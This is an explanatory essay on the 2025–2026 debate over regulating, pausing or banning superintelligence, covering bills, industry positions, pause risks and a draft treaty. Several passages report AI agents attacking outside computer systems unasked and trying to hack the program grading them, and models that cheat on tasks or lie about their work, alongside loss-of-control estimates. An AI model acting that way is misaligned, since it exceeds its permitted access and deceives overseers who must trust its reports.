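# Governing or blocking transformative AI: the benefits of development and the danger of a single controller

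## What is being disputed: whether to build it, how fast, and who controls it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether anyone should build it, how quickly, and under whose supervision. Some think its likely benefits, above all in medicine and science, justify building it under oversight. Others want the law to forbid the most capable systems until their builders can show they are safe. People in both camps also worry that whoever controls the technology, whether a company, a state or an alliance, might gain power over everyone else that nobody could later take back.

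### The main terms

"Transformative" AI is defined by its effects, so a collection of specialised programs might qualify even if none of them could do a whole person's job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by ability. AGI can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, while superintelligence outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the term "powerful AI" for something somewhere between the two, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, which are the companies or state projects that build the most capable models of their time.

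None of these boundaries is sharp, and lawmakers have begun to draw their own. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability and any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Because the second test depends on danger, the ban could cover a system that is still worse than people at many things.

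Six days later, President Donald Trump signed an order that gave the word another official meaning by making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In December, some agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Readers of US government documents written after that September therefore have to check whether "SI" means a hypothetical system beyond human ability or an ordinary chatbot.

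Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because people state their wishes incompletely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which is so capable that it turns everything on Earth into paperclips, including people. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Even perfectly aligned AI could therefore lead to an existential catastrophe if it obeyed the wrong people.

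### From no special rules to a permanent ban

Under the most permissive approach, AI gets no special rules, and developers are subject only to laws that apply to every business, such as those on fraud and negligence. The current US administration leans this way. In the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributed American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

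Reporting and testing rules are somewhat more demanding. A developer examines its models for dangerous abilities and tells a regulator or the public what it finds, but it still decides whether to go ahead. Companies can take on such duties voluntarily. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement of this kind between the White House and six companies, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The European Union's AI Act, which began to take effect in 2024, instead places special legal obligations on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

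Licensing moves the decision to the state. A developer must meet a safety standard to get permission to proceed. The Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval before a company deployed an advanced system. A government could also require a licence earlier, before training begins. The timing matters because thieves can steal a trained model, and its developer can use it internally, long before any release.

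Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause, by contrast, temporarily halts any development beyond a given level of capability. The Sanders-Casar bill also includes a pause, which would stop work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

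A conditional prohibition has no fixed end date and lasts until certain conditions are met. In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for superintelligence to be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, with no conditions for lifting it.

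The order of these policies is only rough. A licence whose standard nobody can meet works as a ban, and a short pause may burden a developer less than years of tight pacing. *Debating Superintelligence* (DebateUS, 2026), a beginner's guide for debaters, treats the October 2025 statement as effectively a permanent ban. It argues that the statement's condition is circular, because nobody may build a superintelligence until it is proven controllable, and that can't be proven without building one. The argument fails if experiments on weaker systems can supply the proof, but whether they can is disputed.

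People also favor different policies for different systems. In a single bill, Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, and would pause and then license the most advanced systems short of it. Calling someone "for" or "against" AI development is therefore not very informative without specifying which systems they have in mind.

### How much development, and under whose control

Each of these policies also gives someone power, and people who agree on a policy may disagree about who that should be. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's case for slowing down, and thinks a race among a handful of unconstrained companies is likely to lead to the worst possible outcomes. But he objects to giving Amodei, whose company was then ahead in the race and preparing to go public, a leading role in deciding how fast the race should go. Conversely,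 two people may both want a federal regulator but disagree about whether it should ever approve development.

How much AI development to allow and who should control it are separate questions, and almost any answer to one can be combined with almost any answer to the other. Some of the examples below come from the history of weapons because nobody has yet tried those combinations with AI.

| How much development | Who controls it | Example |
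|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Many states, by treaty | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 |
| Prohibited | One state, by national law | The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence |
| Permitted after approval | Competing firms, with a national agency granting licences | The Sanders-Casar rule for other advanced systems |
| Permitted for one organisation | Many states, through an international agency | The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, which went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed |
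| Permitted for one organisation | One state | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |
| Permitted without special rules | Whichever firms can afford to compete | The approach of the US order of June 2026 |

A present-day Manhattan Project for AI would be a centralised project, meaning that only one organisation may train the most capable models. The United States has no such project. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Secretary of Energy is to combine the government's laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data into a single research system. Although this is a state project, private companies continue to train their own models, so it is not centralised in this sense.

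An agency that grants licences decides who may build, while the enforcer of a ban decides which systems count as forbidden, whose computers to inspect and, if the ban is conditional, when it ends. A state that enforced a ban on others while exempting its own laboratories would have more power than any licensing agency. The feared outcome is usually called monopoly (one firm's control of a market) when the controller is a company, and hegemony (dominance over all others) when it is a state or coalition.

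Americans seem concerned about both whether to build superhuman AI and who controls it. In a 2025 survey that DebateUS cites, 64% of US adults wanted developers either to prove that they could control superhuman AI and make it safe before building it, or never to build it at all, and 74% worried about AI concentrating power in technology companies. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the survey, campaigns against developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

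### A short history

The argument is older than the technology.

- In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might end in human extinction. He expected intelligent robots to be possible by about 2030, and called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research altogether.
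- That October the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, later made the fuller case: he shared Joy's fears, thought that governments would never carry out a ban, and wanted international agencies with the power to verify and enforce rules.
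- In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, arguing that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could be catastrophic and that humanity might get only one chance to build it correctly.
- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on.
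- In October 2025 the institute followed with its statement on superintelligence, which asked for a prohibition with no fixed term.
- On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted.

The main change by 2026 was in the AI itself. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could hardly write one line of working code; now they write most of the leading AI companies' software, and they have made similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. They also now work as agents, carrying out tasks on computers by themselves. Amodei wrote in September that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing a growing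 share of the work of building the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. That same summer, agents being tested at OpenAI attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but milder incidents. Superintelligence in the strict sense remains hypothetical in December 2026, though Giella reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that it is coming soon. The new abilities also changed the case for delay. In 2023 Amodei had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought researchers had plenty to study and that an extra year or two would be worth having.

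Days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, and Berkowitz described legislators as realising that they could win votes by cracking down. Opponents of a slowdown responded quickly, largely with arguments about control. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that American restraint would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government; if they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. Chinese critics dismissed the essay as fearmongering and as Cold War strategy disguised as concern for safety, according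 to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*.

The company heads still did not support a ban. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also objected to the assumption, which he thought lay behind much of the debate, that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the chance depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, and the right choices can make it very small.

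## The case for developing advanced AI under oversight

Most people who want advanced AI built under oversight agree with supporters of a ban that the technology is dangerous. They differ over how bad the alternatives are. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could bring very large benefits, above all in medicine.
2. Forgoing those benefits, or getting them late, costs lives.
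3. Oversight can greatly lower the risks of development.
4. A ban would do more harm than oversight would.
5. So governments should let development go ahead under oversight.

Someone who expects enormous benefits can still want a ban if they think oversight will fail. Much of the dispute is therefore about how oversight and bans would work in practice.

### The benefits, and the cost of going without them

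Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and he also hopes for a revival of democracy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives a personal reason for urgency. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

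Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now also makes an ambitious case for its benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines doctors regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's, and therapies that return old people to full youthful health. He thinks an aligned superintelligence would also make humanity safer, because it could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

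It is less clear how quickly such discoveries would reach patients. AI may well speed up the search for drugs, but clinical trials take years, because of regulation and because new drugs can harm the people who try them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start from this delay and ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by allowing more testing in computer simulations. Bostrom concedes that AI short of superintelligence probably wouldn't cut death rates quickly, for much the same reason. Amodei's timeline of five to ten years therefore seems to depend on reforms to medicine as well as on better models.

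Bostrom argues that humanity cannot stay safe by refusing to develop superintelligence, because about 170,000 people already die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He therefore rejects several critics' comparison of its development to Russian roulette, a game that anyone can survive by refusing to play. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, facing a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's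 tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

The surgery comparison has limits. A heart patient consents to the operation, whereas a developer that launched a superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, few of whom had agreed to it. Humanity as a whole is also not terminally ill, because individuals die but their descendants carry on, and extinction would end that. In the paper, Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people now alive, and on that basis he calculates that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking. The comparison is much more persuasive about what would be good for today's population than about the survival of the species. Interests also differ among people now alive, and Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an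 early launch, since they have less time to wait and less to lose.

### How oversight might lower the risk

Supporters of oversight argue that researchers learn how to make AI safe mostly by working on AI itself. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. He compares alignment research on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom expects an especially productive period just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system under controlled conditions and get its help with the safety work. He summarizes his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely. A ban on all further development would cut off this source of knowledge, though a ban on superintelligence alone would leave many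 weaker models to study.

The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic already had were not good enough. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026 also tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and Anthropic's incidents were milder. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The case for oversight depends on stronger safeguards, such as Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside every frontier developer.

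Governments can intervene, as the US government did in June 2026 when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Knowing which models to stop is harder. Bostrom warns that regulators could struggle to write precise enough safety criteria, and that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

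### Three versions of the position

The heads of the frontier companies want their own companies to develop advanced AI under regulation. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals start to compete on safety. He argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Parekh reported that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed Amodei's call to slow down. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

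All of these companies stand to earn a lot from continued development, so their agreement that it should continue is weak evidence that it should. Amodei's choice between lost benefits and authoritarian AI also leaves out a temporary ban that includes authoritarian states, which would only delay the benefits. Such a ban may be unattainable, but the last step of his plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, so he doesn't regard agreement with them as hopeless.

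Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who are founding a research organisation named STABL, put much less weight on the frontier companies. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what the models can do. In their view, the executives who predict a century of progress in a few years and some of the industry's fiercest critics both treat AI's capability as nearly the only thing that matters, which is why the critics concentrate on slowing it down. At the other extreme are people who want technology to fit existing professions and rules, and who resist self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers.

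Kapoor and colleagues recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to attacks and accidents. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that work even when people who would misuse a model have access to one, and they consider alignment only one part of the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view that it is like a separate species.

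Institutions usually take years to reform, so whether they can keep up depends largely on how far AI can speed up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If agents soon begin to pass, there may be too little time for the reforms Kapoor and colleagues want.

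Ben Goertzel, who founded SingularityNET, a decentralised network for AI services, opposes bans and also distrusts the companies' slowdown. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "extremely incorrect" and Amodei's proposal dubious. He would rather have many independent groups develop AGI, so that no company or government owns it. That would partly address the worry about a single controller but make oversight harder, since an agency can place inspectors in five companies far more easily than in five thousand.

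### How a pause could backfire

Supporters of a conditional prohibition don't propose to give up the benefits of AI permanently. Their opponents therefore have to show either that the delay alone would do too much harm or that the ban would go wrong. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects. He considers them plausible but assigns them no probabilities.

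Several arguments against a pause concern timing. A pause might come too early for researchers to do much with it, and people who thought it had been pointless would be less willing to pause again when it mattered. Ignored warnings could have a similar effect if no catastrophe followed, because the people who gave them would lose credibility. According to *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to Sanders's demand for an immediate pause by asking "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. Amodei's account of how much researchers can now learn from existing models partly answers Patel's question. Bostrom adds that a pause would prolong the world's exposure to other dangers, including those from existing AI, that more advanced AI might have helped to contain.

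A badly designed law could produce what Bostrom calls "safety theater". Companies would spend their effort on paperwork and useful applications would arrive more slowly, but the real risks would be no lower.

Development could also continue elsewhere, underground or in less cooperative states. If the law exempted national security, work would shift to the military, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. Even an international agreement might fail if some members cheated. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) makes the same point more forcefully, predicting that a Western ban would give China a monopoly on superintelligence, that North Korea, Iran or criminal gangs might build their own, and that only a "good" superintelligence could protect people from a bad one.

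These dangers are not equally likely. A purely Western ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue, but a treaty that bound China would not, provided that China complied. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, so a criminal gang is more likely to steal a model than to build one. The Mindplex essay also describes creating superintelligent "mind children" as a cosmic duty and admits that this belief alone would require opposing any ban, so the practical arguments evidently did not decide its position.

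Ending a pause could also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If companies kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms while nobody was allowed to train new models, unused computing power and ideas would accumulate. Whoever resumed first could then advance very rapidly, without society having had a chance to adapt to intermediate systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, where no government could control them. Limiting chip production during the pause would reduce this danger, but at a higher economic cost.

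The economic cost of a pause could be high. Bostrom thinks a pause might cause a recession, and that people who had lost hope of growth would fight harder over existing resources. Optimism about AI was the main driver of stock market gains in the year to September 2026, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), so share prices would probably fall. But *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) points out that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. A pause could still cause a downturn first, because investors can sell shares in an afternoon, while engineers and construction crews need months or years to move to other work.

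Bostrom's remaining worries are political. A campaign for a pause might radicalise some of its supporters, or alert governments to AI's strategic value and so intensify competition between them. AI companies might unite against the campaign and sideline their own safety researchers. Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful state apparatus. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, who runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, told a conference in November 2026 that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

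Much of this also applies to oversight. Legislators can write a bad licensing law as easily as a bad ban, and a strict licensing regime in one country gives developers a reason to move to another. Empty rules may be a greater danger under licensing, because an agency that judges each system separately has more chances to make mistakes than one that enforces a single clear threshold. Supporters of oversight can reply that developers have less reason to evade rules that let them keep working. This is plausible for light rules, but less so for rules strict enough to stop a dangerous system.

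The dangers of a pause also depend on who carries it out. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, since this requires no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he puts the current lead at only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would raise more of the problems he lists, especially if it grew out of a mass movement against AI. A worldwide prohibition with effective verification might keep the work from moving into military laboratories, but it would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. Bostrom also mentions a more modest option, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

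### Whether development would start again

For anyone who expects great benefits from AI, the most serious item on Bostrom's list is a pause that never ends, because it would turn a delay into a permanent loss. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how this might happen. It attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, and to the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, and the recent crisis over Jensen Huang at Nvidia showed how easily investors take fright. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a period in which funding dries up, and only Moore's law would be left to move the field forward.

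Even if all of this is right, AI would still progress after a pause, only slowly. Restarting would cost less each year as computing became cheaper. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the field recovered both times. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the fear that unused computing power would build up during a pause. If investors fled, companies would buy fewer chips and little computing power would accumulate. If it did accumulate, developers could restart quickly. A short pause might cause the sudden jump and a long one the winter, but the same pause is unlikely to cause both.

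In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a halt to AI development is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also sees no reason to assume that today's society is so much more capable of acting than future ones that it should make a huge sacrifice to keep the decision for itself.

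Development could also stall through repeated postponement, even if no one forgot about it. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water, perhaps indefinitely. Governments might do the same each time the launch date arrived. The people with influence over the decision might also always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and by the time they grew old a new group would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and he is more concerned about a world in which one dominant power or international body decides.

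Some bans on technology have lasted. Many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning after scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in the 1990s, and few people are campaigning to legalise it. But hardly anyone wants a clone. The pressure to resume AI development would be far stronger, because nearly everyone would want benefits such as a cure for cancer. A permanent halt seems unlikely unless a single authority controlled development everywhere.

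Grace also replies more broadly that the stakes of over-regulation are "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She thinks badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident, which she also considers a minor harm. This overlooks some of Bostrom's cases, such as a rule that pushed development into secret military programmes, which could make AI more dangerous without slowing it much. She also doesn't share his unease about mass politics, and thinks involving the public is not very dangerous.

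How much harm over-regulation does depends partly on whose lives count. Suppose that needless rules delayed a superintelligence by ten years, and that it would have prevented every death. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during the delay. That is a large loss, although human extinction would kill some eight billion people and prevent all later generations from existing. Grace's comparison therefore holds by a wide margin for anyone who gives those generations much weight. If only the lives of people now alive count, rules that caused a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about eight percentage points to be worth it.

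## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Many supporters of a ban think it would lower the risk of extinction by far more than eight percentage points. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90% if governments left it unregulated. He said this in a November 2025 debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of extinction is reason to stop. They point out that nuclear safety rules guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

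### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement with two conditions for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and can keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The institute did not set a figure for either condition or say who would judge when they had been met.

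The first signatories of the call for a prohibition included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was once the most senior US military officer. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, an adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the Future of Life Institute's website later showed over 134,000 signatures.

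They signed for different reasons. According to Tegmark, Mullen saw a system that nobody could control as a threat to national security. Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers with no economic value would have to live on handouts, and religious leaders thought superintelligence would damage human dignity. Solving the control problem would remove only Mullen's worry. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still put everyone out of work, so many signatories might oppose lifting the ban even after the first condition was met.

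The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that the institute had requested in 2023.

### Two other proposals for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want a longer and broader ban. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on their book's website, they call for a worldwide ban on "advanced AI development for a long period of time". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in 2023, Yudkowsky had already demanded that governments shut down every large training run, including their own and their militaries'. He wanted to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and to lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He said he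 might exempt AI trained only on biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

The two authors accept that no monitoring regime can last forever. One solution they discuss is making people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment. The two authors see little use in a joint international project to build AI safely. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* argues that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can.

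Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes that Britain first prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He makes this case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, which the defence think tank RUSI published in June 2026. He thinks agreement is possible because no government gains from a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty.

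A British ban would achieve little by itself. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company could move the work abroad. The campaign group ControlAI still favours national bans in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, arguing that an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it as much as any other. It opposes a national ban on data centres as unilateral disarmament, because data centres have many other uses. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham in September 2026 to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government answered that this was not the right approach.

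### Why supporters think the law has to step in

The argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside an AI model until it performs well, but researchers can't read the model's goals from those numbers or set those goals by hand. Scher and colleagues add that developers have yet to solve far easier problems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie about what they have done.

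Tegmark and three MIT students tried to calculate the odds for one popular plan, in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, step by step. Even in their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. But this result covers only one method, and opinion in the field is more divided than it suggests. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, so the majority evidently put it lower.

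Browne compares developing superintelligence to the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

Not knowing whether a technology is safe is not enough to justify a ban, since people have often learned to make a technology safe by using it. Tegmark accepts that this worked for cars, which got seat belts and speed limits only after many people had died. But he thinks it stops working when even one mistake would be unacceptable, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb, even if they agree to pay for any damage. He thinks an escaped superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war, which would leave survivors.

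Developers also can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop well short of the danger, while the risk may still look small. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. The incidents of summer 2026 support the claim that developers can't fully control their models, but they are weaker evidence that failure is irreversible, because people recovered from them.

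A company that stops alone loses its place to a rival, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

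The company heads who backed slower development in September 2026 largely confirmed this part of the argument, since they wanted everyone to slow down together. But rules that slow development can be too weak. AI safety experts warned that the legislation Amodei proposed would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Supporters of a ban think it would only delay the benefits of superintelligence. Tegmark argues that if developers could build superintelligence safely in 20 years, people would be much better off waiting than rushing to build it in three. Meanwhile, companies could make narrower tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, which could still cure its diseases later, but it doesn't help the people who would die of them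 in the meantime.

The wait might also be long. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that can last for decades. They doubt that AI could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research itself, because the first systems capable of helping might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and researchers would have to trust these systems' work before knowing how to align them.

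### What a prohibition would contain

Scher and colleagues have also written a full draft treaty (2025) under the same title as their paper. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the working rules depend on how much computation developers use in training. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

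| Training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with the same possibility of exemption |

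These limits are low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, over ten times the highest amount allowed. The treaty would therefore stop the development of far more than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues intend this, because they want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

People could keep using existing models, including chatbots, as long as the models ran on monitored chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small laboratory could experiment freely but would struggle to break the main limit in secret.

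The treaty would also restrict research, which the proposal acknowledges is normally a bad idea. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 chips two years to train today would take the same chips less than a month three years from now. Governments would therefore control or prohibit work on better general training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on more powerful AI chips. Publishing or teaching prohibited research would also be illegal. Work on applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would remain legal, and the technical body could exempt even very large training runs for medicine or self-driving vehicles.

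A state that found credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could respond with sanctions. If nothing else worked, it could attack the facility by hacking or military force.

The draft says that controlling training was enough because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. It warns that once models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use them. According to Amodei, AI was already doing a growing share of this work by the summer of 2026, so a treaty signed now would probably need to be more intrusive than the draft.

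An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have the power to lift the prohibition. It could act only by consensus, so either country could block lifting the ban or tightening it. The veto on tightening is a serious weakness if algorithms keep improving. The head of the technical body could lower the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The members would hold a review conference every three years, and any state could withdraw on twelve months' notice.

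*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, would create a council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, the other ten members would be elected, and most decisions would need only a majority. This would make the limits easier to tighten or loosen, but the United States and China might be reluctant to join a body that could outvote them.

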